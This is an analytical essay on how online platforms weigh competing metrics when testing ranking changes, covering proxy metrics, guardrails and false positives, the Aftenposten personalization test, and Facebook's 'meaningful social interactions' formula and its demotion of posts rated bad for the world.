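Under *strict priority*, the company ranks its metrics and uses a lower one only if the versions tie on all those above it. If time spent ranks first, B wins. If the thermometer gap ranks first and hostile replies second, B and C tie on the gap, since the difference between them could be chance, and C wins on hostile replies. The company doesn't have to decide how much of one metric to give up for another, but the rule can give absurd results. If hostile replies ranked first, a version that cut them by 0.1% would beat the control even if time spent fell by 20%. Ties also become rarer as the test gets larger, and in a large enough test there are none, so the lower metrics are never used.

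A *weighted score* sets the exchange rate openly:

score = change in time − w × change in hostile replies

B scores 1 − 6w and C scores −0.5 + 8w. The two are equal when 14w = 1.5, so C scores higher once w exceeds about 0.11. The control scores zero, so B beats it when w is below 0.17 and C beats it when w is above 0.06. Between those values, both versions improve on the present system, so the platform only has to choose between B and C.

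The weight w can be expressed as time. For someone who uses the platform for 30 minutes a day, 1% of time is 18 seconds, so at the crossover the platform treats a 1% cut in hostile replies as worth about two seconds of that person's day. A long experiment could estimate the right weight if hostile replies mattered only because they drive users away. But if they matter because of what they do to relations between people, data cannot determine w, because it then expresses how much the platform ought to care. The other rules involve the same judgment less visibly, for example in the choice between a 1% and a 0.3% limit or in the order of the list. Stray and colleagues list processes for resolving such trade-offs between values among the field's open problems.

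An *overall evaluation criterion* is a single number used to decide between versions in an online test. It can be a weighted score or one well-chosen metric, such as sessions per user, which Bing chose. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that a good criterion usually takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that a large company may have businesses too different for one number. They add that experimenters can find it hard to understand why the result of a complicated formula changed. In practice these criteria seldom cover every metric that should not deteriorate, so a company may still need guardrail metrics as well. For a social goal, I see a further advantage in a weighted score, because people outside the team can dispute a written weight.

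### Proxies for a goal that is hard to measure

The thermometer gap is the closest of the four metrics to the goal of bridging, and also the noisiest. Companies have the same trouble with their own goals, such as retention, which changes slowly and by small amounts. They therefore often judge tests by a proxy metric, a quicker or less expensive measure used in place of the original. Medicine has a similar practice and calls the substitute a surrogate. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give the example of white blood cell counts, which doctors have used as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS.

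Suppose a platform uses hostile replies as a proxy for the thermometer gap because users who receive many of them have wider gaps. Cutting the replies might not narrow the gap. Strong partisans pick fights and also dislike their opponents, so hostile replies and wide gaps would occur together even if the replies changed nobody's feelings. In that case, hiding the replies would improve the proxy without narrowing the gap.

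Past experiments give better evidence of whether a proxy tracks the goal. Each experiment yields an estimated effect on the proxy and another on the goal, and an analyst can plot the two as one point. If the changes that cut hostile replies most also narrowed the gap most, the analyst has some reason to use the proxy in the next decision.

The chart can still mislead, because both estimates in a pair come from the same users. If chance puts slightly more active people in the treatment group, clicks and return visits both rise, even if the change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulated 1,500 tests in which the correlation was 0.2 between the true effects and 0.7 between the noise in the two estimates. With the amounts of noise they chose, the correlation between the raw estimates is about 0.53. They correct for this with a statistical model that separates noise from true effects.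 An analyst can also split each test's users at random, then take the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the goal from the other.

A useful proxy has to move with the goal and also be precise enough to read. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine the two requirements in one measure, the correlation between the proxy's *measured* effect and the goal's *true* effect:

proxy quality = correlation of the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

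Which of two proxies is the better guide can depend on the size of the test. In an invented example, one proxy has a true correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but in a small test its noise variance is three times the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.8/√(1 + 3) = 0.40. The other has a true correlation of only 0.5, but its noise variance is a quarter of the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.5/√(1 + 0.25) = 0.45, which makes it the better guide. With ten times as many users, the noise variance of each falls to a tenth, and the first proxy becomes the better guide, with a quality of 0.70 compared with 0.49.

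Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, applied the method to 307 past tests of an industrial recommender system. Their best combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30. Under their model, in which effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the proxy and the long-term outcome would move in the same direction in only about 60% of tests. That figure includes tests with tiny effects, where the direction hardly matters, but it is still low for a company with hundreds of experiments and a measurable goal. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a proxy improves and the goal gets worse.

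Another approach, the surrogate index, combines several short-term measures to predict the long-term outcome. Such methods usually rely on causal assumptions, typically that a change affects the outcome only through the measures in the index. A ranking change that hides hostile posts could break that assumption if some users noticed and blamed the other side for censorship.

Sometimes a company can observe both the proxy and the goal. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) studied 15 tests at Netflix with a total of 50 treatment groups. The goal, or "north star", was an outcome he calls plays, and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the treatments significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays. Chou calculated the weights on the two metrics that would have increased plays the most. Clicks got all the weight below about 2 million users per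 group, 52% at 5 million, and only about 10% at 25 million.

His simulations also cover a company that never makes that shift and judges changes only by the proxy. Unless the proxy and the goal are perfectly aligned, a larger test makes the company more likely to launch a change that has no effect on the goal, because the larger sample makes it correctly surer that the proxy moved.

Netflix has also used its archive to compare whole decision rules. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that a comparison on 123 past tests led the company to adopt a new proxy. The researchers chose tests that resembled the ones they expected to run, since a proxy that works for one sort of change may fail for another. To check hostile replies against the thermometer gap, a platform would need a similar archive that included survey answers. It would also have to keep checking,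 because Goodhart's law applies to proxies as soon as teams try to move them.

Chou could calculate his weights because Netflix had already decided that plays were the goal. If time spent and good relations are both goals in their own right, past experiments can't be used to calculate the weight on hostile replies in the same way.

### False positives and rules fixed in advance

Every metric added to a test adds another chance of a false alarm, where a difference appears even though the change had no effect. If ten independent metrics are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real metrics are correlated, since people who comment more also tend to spend more time. This usually lowers the chance of a false alarm, though it can remain well above 5%.

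Half of these false alarms are in the unwelcome direction. If a team decides in advance which direction counts as better for each metric, its chance of a false *success* is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If it waits for the results before deciding whether more comments mean conversation or quarrelling, it can present any false alarm as a success, and the chance goes back up to 40%.

A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. Testing each of ten metrics at 0.5% keeps the combined false-alarm rate just under 5%, but the test needs about 70% more users to keep the same power. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the correction suits a rule that launches a change if *any* metric improves. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a harmful change must still pass the guardrail it damages. However, requiring a change to pass every guardrail can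 lead to good changes being rejected. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing all five, so the test needs more users.

Social scientists often deal with the problem through preregistration. Before seeing any data, they publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Spotify's decision rule partly serves the same purpose inside a company, by specifying which results lead to which decision. For the invented test, the team might name hostile replies as the metric to reduce, set a 1% limit on lost time, and require a breakdown of comments by side and tone. The team could still explore other results afterwards, but would treat them as ideas for the next test. A plan doesn't prevent a company from choosing metrics that are easy to improve, and the company can easily abandon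 a plan it hasn't published.

### When measures of division disagree

Metrics for a single social goal can also conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn note that researchers increasingly measure division in several ways, including resistance to working with the other party and willingness to use violent tactics against it. Someone could feel warmer toward opponents and still approve of violence in some circumstances.

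The largest comparison of such outcomes is a megastudy, a single experiment that tests many treatments side by side. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) separately measured partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence among 32,059 participants. Many treatments reduced animosity. The most effective ones showed participants sympathetic people with different political beliefs, or emphasized identities that both parties share. Other treatments most reduced support for undemocratic practices, mainly those that corrected false beliefs about the other side's views or warned that democracy could collapse.

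*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes earlier research on a film of about four and a half minutes, originally a brewery's commercial, in which pairs of strangers build a bar together, learn that they disagree about politics, and stay to talk over a beer. Watching it reduced partisan animosity by 0.53 standard deviations but did not substantially change antidemocratic attitudes, so a platform that measured only animosity would have considered the film a great success.

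Judging a treatment is harder when its effects conflict. Suppose one lowers animosity by 3 points on a 100-point scale but raises support for violence by 1 point. Dominance can't settle the case, because the treatment is better on one metric and worse on the other. A guardrail blocks the treatment if support for violence is measured and the limit on its increase is below 1 point. Strict priority rejects the treatment if support for violence ranks first and accepts it if animosity does. A weighted score accepts it if one point of support for violence counts for less than three points of animosity.

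An average rise of 1 point on a 100-point scale of support for violence could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in a hundred went from complete opposition to complete support. The second is far more dangerous, but a weighted score based on averages treats the two alike. It therefore seems best to make support for violence a strict guardrail, requiring evidence that the new version doesn't increase it, and to look separately at the people with the most extreme answers.

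### A newspaper's two lists of indicators

Many news organizations have had to make these choices because they have a public mission as well as a business. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Aftenposten, Norway's largest printed newspaper, whose online front page mixes articles placed by editors with articles ranked by software. The existing software gave a weight of 50% to an article's popularity, 25% to its recency and news value, and 25% to how often readers who saw it clicked. The new version reduced these weights to 40%, 20% and 20% and gave the remaining 20% to a prediction of the individual reader's interest. Editors kept control of the top four positions and a few others.

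The test ran for 34 days, from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, on about 58,000 subscribers who used the mobile version. The team judged it on two lists of indicators, one for user engagement and one for journalistic values. The first covered how much people clicked and read, and how many articles appeared on their screens (impressions). The second covered the spread of topics, the share of displayed articles that got at least one click, and how much popular articles dominated.

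| Indicator | Existing ranking | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per impression | 0.524 | 0.601 |
| Impressions per user | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per user | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Seconds per article clicked | 103 | 105 |
| Inequality of clicks across sections (0 = even) | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Displayed articles clicked by anyone, daily | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

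The headline result is that clicks per impression rose by 14.6%. But clicks per user rose by only 1.2%, while impressions fell by 11.7%. If people had clicked as often as before, the fall in impressions alone would have raised clicks per impression by 13%. Whether the headline result is an improvement therefore depends heavily on whether fewer impressions are good.

Holzleitner and colleagues think the fall in impressions is a good sign, because readers had to scroll less to find something they wanted. They write in their list of indicators that impressions need "contextual interpretation", and the other metrics mostly support their view. Readers did not click less, and the share of clicks that they abandoned almost at once stayed at 1.5%. The overall difference in impressions per user is significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so it would not survive a Bonferroni correction for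 five metrics. In the daily figures, however, the fall is significant at the 1% level among light, medium and heavy users.

The journalistic results are weaker evidence than they appear, because two of them describe the readership as a whole rather than individual readers. For example, two readers might each open eight articles on politics and two on culture before personalization. If one then opens ten on politics and the other ten on culture, clicks are split evenly between the sections, although each person reads less widely than before. The number of different articles shown per day rose from 142 to 245, but some increase is almost inevitable when people get different lists.

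*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020), an earlier study at a Dutch financial newspaper, avoided this problem by measuring the variety within each reader's list. It compared the top five personalized articles with five that editors had chosen. The personalized lists were more varied by section and content but less varied by author, so the newspaper had to decide which kind of diversity it wanted before it could judge whether personalization had improved it.

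Holzleitner and colleagues used no weights or formal rule to combine their two lists. They read nearly every indicator as favourable or unchanged, so the personalized ranking came close to dominating the old one, and Aftenposten put it into production. The researchers expect it to improve subscriber loyalty and leave readers better informed, but both lists consist of proxies, and the test did not measure cancellations or what readers knew. They plan longer tests to find out whether the new ranking helps retain subscribers.

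## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula

Aftenposten kept its two lists of indicators separate, so it never had to decide how many clicks a more varied front page was worth. In January 2018 Facebook tried something more ambitious, a single weighted score for a social goal. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts at the centre of the site, would now aim to help people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He said the change would strengthen the bonds between users and improve their well-being. Facebook turned this goal into an internal points formula called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

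In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, told users that Facebook would predict which posts they might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed. His examples included a friend asking for travel recommendations and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. These cases are quite different, since the discussion under a news article may be an argument between strangers. Mosseri warned publishers that they would probably lose reach, especially if people seldom commented on their posts. He also promised that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

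### Two motives

Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. In their *Wall Street Journal* report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz used such documents to describe two motives for the change.

Facebook publicly justified the change by citing research suggesting that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

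The company said less about its other motive, a concern that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect that professional video and articles had contributed.

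Reversing the fall in comments and improving well-being are compatible motives as long as the extra comments are friendly. An employee connected the two in a training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But the motives conflict when comments are hostile, because an insult adds to the number of comments without improving anyone's well-being. The formula's success at the stated goal therefore depended on whether it could distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones.

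### How Facebook set the weights

The News Feed team chose its new goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to find the weights. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, for CNN, that to find them Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

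The team also looked at experiments that gave some people's posts a few more likes and other people's a few more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write in response to each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected both motives, since they drew on what people called meaningful and on what would get them to post more.

The scale for the first half of 2018 was as follows.

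| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two news reports give different points for event responses. Hagey and Horwitz list 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP, while Metz lists 15 for an RSVP. A comment, message or reshare counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also counted if it contained a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

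Facebook added up the points to measure how well the News Feed was doing, and it also ranked posts by how many points it expected them to produce.

This example compares two invented posts, a friend's photo of her new baby and a news page's post about a disputed school rule. For simplicity, it assumes a multiplier of 1 for friends and counts actual interactions, whereas Facebook's ranking used predicted ones.

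| | Baby photo | School rule |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 40 → 40 points | 10 → 10 points |
| Reactions | 10 "love" → 50 | 20 "angry" → 100 |
| Significant comments | 6 → 180 | 40 → 1,200 |
| Subtotal | 270 | 1,310 |
| Closeness | × 1 (friends) | × 0.3 (strangers) |
| Score | 270 | 393 |

The quarrel scores higher even though the multiplier removes 70% of its points, and it would still score higher with 27 comments. If the same people had been friends, their quarrel would have earned the full 1,310 points.

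The formula gave a five-word insult the same 30 points as a five-word congratulation. It considered who was talking to whom, as the survey respondents wanted, but not how they treated each other. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited because the document describing it doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

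### What the tests found

A Facebook spokeswoman said the company tested the formula three times, at various strengths, before launch. Most of the public results are from later in 2018.

| Measure | Result | Bearing on closer ties and well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on Facebook | Fell | None by itself |
| Comments | Decline slowed | Depends on what people wrote |
| People using Facebook daily | Mostly rose | None by itself |
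| Users reporting the highest satisfaction | Up 0.5% | Weak |
| General well-being, survey of 100,000 | No difference | Direct |
| Users' view of their feeds | Many saw a drop in quality | Indirect |

The first three results come from tests in August 2018, and Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the change worked from a business perspective. But according to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, the time people spent looking at their News Feeds rose over 2018. Total time on Facebook could still have fallen, since it includes more than the News Feed and the periods differ. Zuckerberg had predicted a fall, and it fits a shift away from passive video, but people can also spend less time on a site because it has become unpleasant.

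The satisfaction result, which Cunningham and colleagues took from a 2018 holdback, is tiny. If 20% of users had been at the top level before, a 0.5% increase in their number would raise that share to 20.1%. Other survey measures, including how relevant the feed was and whether it showed people important to the user, hardly changed, if at all. The question about important people comes closest to measuring the goal of closer ties. It should also have been among the easiest to shift, since the change was meant to show people more of their friends.

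The well-being survey, the six-month comparison mentioned earlier, is the only direct test of the other half of the goal, and it suggests that any average benefit to viewers was very small at most. Data scientists also repeated surveys on feed quality during the summer of 2018, but those results are harder to interpret because other events could also have changed people's opinions over those months.

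According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than material from distant acquaintances. This supports showing users more posts from friends and family, but comparing kinds of post doesn't establish that anyone's friendships improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that the part of the formula favouring comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

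The business results were uneven too. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company had moved 11 countries to a mix of MSI and more video. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

### How publishers and parties responded

All of these tests compared viewers, so because of interference they would miss any change in what publishers and politicians wrote for everyone.

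Some authors changed their content in response to the formula. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform." Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook analysis that November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

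Political parties said much the same. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the algorithm for a shift in its posts, which the team estimated had gone from half negative to 80% negative. If the party posts 100 times a week, that is 30 more negative posts, and its followers in a holdback group get them too, whatever formula ranks their feeds. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

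The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its attacks. A statistic from Spain is even weaker evidence. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017. That period began before Facebook introduced the formula, and the separatist crisis could easily explain the rise. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the *Journal* that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before Facebook existed.

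Stone is right about the origin of the world's divisions, but the parties were complaining about an incentive. The best evidence that the incentive was real is that publishers and parties in several countries described it in the same terms despite their different interests. Nobody knows how large its effect was.

### Angry reactions and downstream points

Facebook staff proposed several corrections to the formula, beginning with the emoji reactions. In 2017, the company had counted each of the five newer reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emotion takes more effort than a like. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the *Washington Post*, reports that Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation,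 toxic posts and low-quality news.

Staff then proposed giving different reactions different weights, but the company backed away at the last minute because this would have meant treating some emotions as better than others. One employee argued, much as critics of bridging do, that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. In 2020, after further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to a document that Metz cites, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

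After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and they were as active as before. The steady activity is not so surprising, because people clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the *Post*'s headline for implying that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. The criticism is fair, since Facebook rewarded strong reactions in general, including anger.

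The correction was also limited. With the September 2020 reaction weights and comments still at 30 points, the baby photo in the example would score 240 and the school rule post 363. The school rule post stays ahead because nearly all its points come from comments. Facebook also lowered the scores of posts it considered harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred and a few reached a billion, so a post with a billion points stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score.

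Another correction concerned reshares. Besides a viewer's own predicted response to a post, the formula counted *downstream MSI*, the shares and comments that the post was likely to collect as people passed it on. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of resharing a post, and a reshare would earn 400 points from people further along the chain. The downstream term then adds 8 points, which may be more than the points expected from the user's own actions. The term adds little to the score of a stranger's baby photo, because few people would reshare it. Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

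In early tests, reducing the downstream term for civic (political) and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. This worked only where software recognized a post as political, and Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan, notes that the software missed much of the political content in many countries at risk of violence. The team proposed a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. One test condition would remove the downstream term from all posts, another would slow fast-moving reshares, and the third would demote posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. The team planned to track inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as MSI and sessions.

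### The dispute over going further

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the downstream change beyond civic and health posts. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but didn't think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Facebook was thus using MSI to limit changes meant to correct MSI. Zuckerberg's position would make sense if the points measured meaningful interactions, because a large drop would then be a loss to users as well as to the company. But his staff were disputing whether they did, and to settle it Facebook would have had to separate friendly comments from hostile ones. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list an internal note on a plan to do part of this by filtering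 engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments out of the metric.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied to the *Journal* that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook has an integrity team to find such problems. The company's spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook continually updates the formula. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. Facebook did correct the formula, but it took about five months to respond to losing users in India and more than a year to remove the weight on anger after its researchers had linked it to toxic posts.

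### Political content since 2021

In 2021 Facebook went beyond the downstream term and reduced the weight of comments and shares themselves, but only for political posts. In *Political Content in Feeds*, a notice the company updated until 2025, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) explained that many users wanted less politics in their feeds. Tests began that February, and in August the company started putting less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give it negative feedback. The notice uses the phrase "less emphasis", but an internal description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues says Facebook removed *all* the weight on predicted comments and shares. Backstrom said this was because the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

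In the example, this change finally ranks the baby photo above the post about the school rule. If the software classes the rule as political, the post loses its 1,200 comment points and scores 3, while the photo keeps its 240. But a thread in which neighbours discuss the rule politely would lose just as much. The tests measured whether people saw less political content and less content that they did not find valuable. They saw less of both, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. For a goal like bridging, a drop in political content is as ambiguous as a drop in comments. An update in April 2023 came closer to separating good conversations from quarrels by giving more weight to predictions of whether users would call a post informative, meaningful or worth their time.

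The working paper *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) analyses 2.5 million Facebook posts by Italian politicians and by pages it classes as extremist. Average views per post for re-elected members of parliament fell by 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000, and the decline began about ten months before the announced worldwide launch. The extremist pages' views per post fell only modestly, and they published so much more that their total weekly reach increased. The study had no comparison group of non-political pages, so other changes at Facebook may account for part of the fall.

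*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) did include a comparison group, made up of 21 non-news pages such as shops and sports leagues. Reactions to posts by 40 American news organizations fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the non-news pages rose. Low-quality news sources had especially large declines, unlike the extremist pages in Italy. Reactions are an indirect measure of how many people saw a post, and Facebook made other changes to news in those years, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the comment and share weights.

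Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed course in January 2025. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reports that the company promised a "more personalized approach" and more political recommendations for people whose behaviour suggested they wanted them. By late 2025 the Italian members' reach had recovered to 65% of its earlier level. In the United States, reactions to news also rose, most of all for low-quality sources. However, that recovery began around the 2024 election, and Talaga and colleagues have data only up to mid-February 2025.

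Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company will treat politics more like other subjects. Meta may recommend political posts from accounts users don't follow, and users can adjust how much political content they see.

The stated purpose of the ranking has also changed. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says the system orders posts by predicting what each user will find "most valuable and relevant". That is close to the aim Zuckerberg set aside in 2018, which was to help people find relevant content. The predictions it lists include whether someone will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, follow a link or click "Show more". Some still concern friends, such as whether a user has a strong intent to interact with a connection, but none concerns well-being or how people treat each other. The page covers only posts from friends,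 groups and pages the user has chosen to follow. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system that selects the posts Facebook suggests from elsewhere.

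## Facebook's tests of posts rated "bad for the world"

The "meaningful social interactions" formula gave points for comments regardless of what they said, so a post's score didn't show whether people welcomed or deplored it. To find out, Facebook surveyed users in 2020 about whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". That November, engineers and data scientists used the company's internal network to share the results of several experiments based on the answers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described the experiments in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

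An internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues found that users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if many people had seen it. This was especially true of the top 1–2% of posts by reach, which also got fewer "good" answers than average.

Some employees found this alarming, since it suggests that Facebook gave its biggest audiences to posts that users thought harmful. Part of the pattern could instead come from differences in who rated the posts. A post that stays among friends gets its ratings from sympathetic readers, while one that reaches millions also gets ratings from strangers and opponents. A post's ratings might therefore fall as it spreads, even if Facebook ranked posts without regard to their content. Facebook could have checked this by having the same random sample of users rate both widely seen and little-seen posts.

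### Strong demotion and weak demotion

The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and the ranking system demoted those posts.

In early tests, the demotion reduced the amount of objectionable content users saw. But users also opened Facebook less often, which lowered sessions, a metric that executives watched closely. According to an internal summary, the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried a different approach.

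The team's next version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, and sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved it.

Three hypothetical posts show how a demotion that covers more posts can achieve less. Suppose the strong version cuts a post's score by 80% if the model predicts at least an 80% chance that users would call it bad for the world. The weak version cuts the score by 30%, but applies to any post with at least a 60% chance.

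| Post | Chance of "bad" | Original score | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour about stolen ballots | 85% | 400 | 80 | 280 |
| Sneer at a rival party | 65% | 260 | 260 | 182 |
| Report on a local flood | 20% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The strong version sends the rumour to the bottom. The weak version demotes two posts instead of one, but the rumour still comes first. If posts like the rumour bring some people back to the app, this would explain why the number of sessions did not fall under the weak version.

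### How sessions decided the outcome

Facebook's decision fits a guardrail on sessions. The strong version reduced objectionable content more but also reduced sessions, while the weak version reduced it less, with no detected drop in sessions. Roose and colleagues don't give the size of either effect, so outsiders can't tell how much further the strong version would have reduced objectionable content or how many sessions Facebook would have lost. The weak version may also have reduced sessions by too little for the test to detect.

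Jeff Horwitz, the journalist who reported on the points formula, has given a rough idea of how much lost use Facebook would tolerate. Harvard Magazine's *Facebook's Failures* (2024) quotes him as saying that a 30% cut in misinformation that reduced daily use by 0.1% was "dead on arrival" at Facebook. For every billion daily users, 0.1% is a million people. Horwitz was describing a general attitude, not this particular test, but that attitude would explain what happened.

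A limit on how far sessions may fall is not unreasonable in itself. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. If so, a large fall in visits is a loss to users as well as to the company.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the *Times* that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. He added that the employees who had spoken to the paper had no authority over such decisions. His statement doesn't rule out a guardrail, since a company can want a change for many reasons and still reject any version that reduces visits. He was also talking about time spent, while the internal summary is about sessions.

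US senators later asked the company how it resolves conflicts between its main goals and its integrity metrics, which track harmful and rule-breaking content, and who decides. Meta (2023) replied in writing that it aims to build the best app over the long term, and that safety and security are an important part of this. It also said it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't cover the choice Facebook faced in 2020, which was whether to accept fewer sessions in order to show less objectionable content.

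Concerns other than sessions also constrained such projects. Facebook staff had built a model to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. This would have addressed a major weakness of the points formula. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told the *Times* that Facebook used the model only in groups, because on pages it would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that the decision was based on politics or usage. He said the model could penalize publishers for comments their followers wrote, and that hostile users could reduce a page's reach by filling it with abuse. Rosen's second objection applies to any signal that a page's opponents can produce at will.

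### What the question measures

Workshop participants often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A person can enjoy a cruel joke, for example, and still think it is bad for the world. The second question can therefore reveal harm that clicks and satisfaction ratings would miss.

Asking whether a post is "bad for the world" requires people to guess at its effects on others, and partisans may call the other side's posts bad. Suppose respondents are split evenly between left and right, and 40% of them call a post bad for the world. That could be 40% of each side, or 80% of the left and nobody on the right. A model trained on the overall share would treat the two cases alike, although the first post offends people on both sides and the second may just be an ordinary political argument. A platform pursuing bridging would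 have to analyze the two sides' answers separately.

According to *Ranking by engagement*, platforms often try several wordings of a question, compare the answers with their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, and use the results to decide which to keep. Tom Cunningham says this is why questions like "is this good for the world?" sound awkward. The workshop paper makes a more specific claim, which it attributes to former Facebook employees, that the company chose this question because it tracked other measures of misinformation. The paper cites Cunningham's own essay for this, so the two accounts are not independent. An internal document describes the question as "meant to support demotion models", which fits the claim but doesn't prove it.

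Cunningham also suggests that platforms don't want to be seen judging content, so they prefer to justify demotions by appealing to what users want. He writes that in 2020 News Feed engineers had instructions to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of user preferences.

If fact-checkers rate certain posts false and users call the same posts bad for the world, the agreement is normally evidence that both measures are valid. That evidence is weaker if the company searched for the agreement. A team that tries 20 survey questions and keeps the one that best matches its misinformation scores will find a good match almost regardless of what the public thinks, so the match doesn't prove that the public shares the team's judgment.

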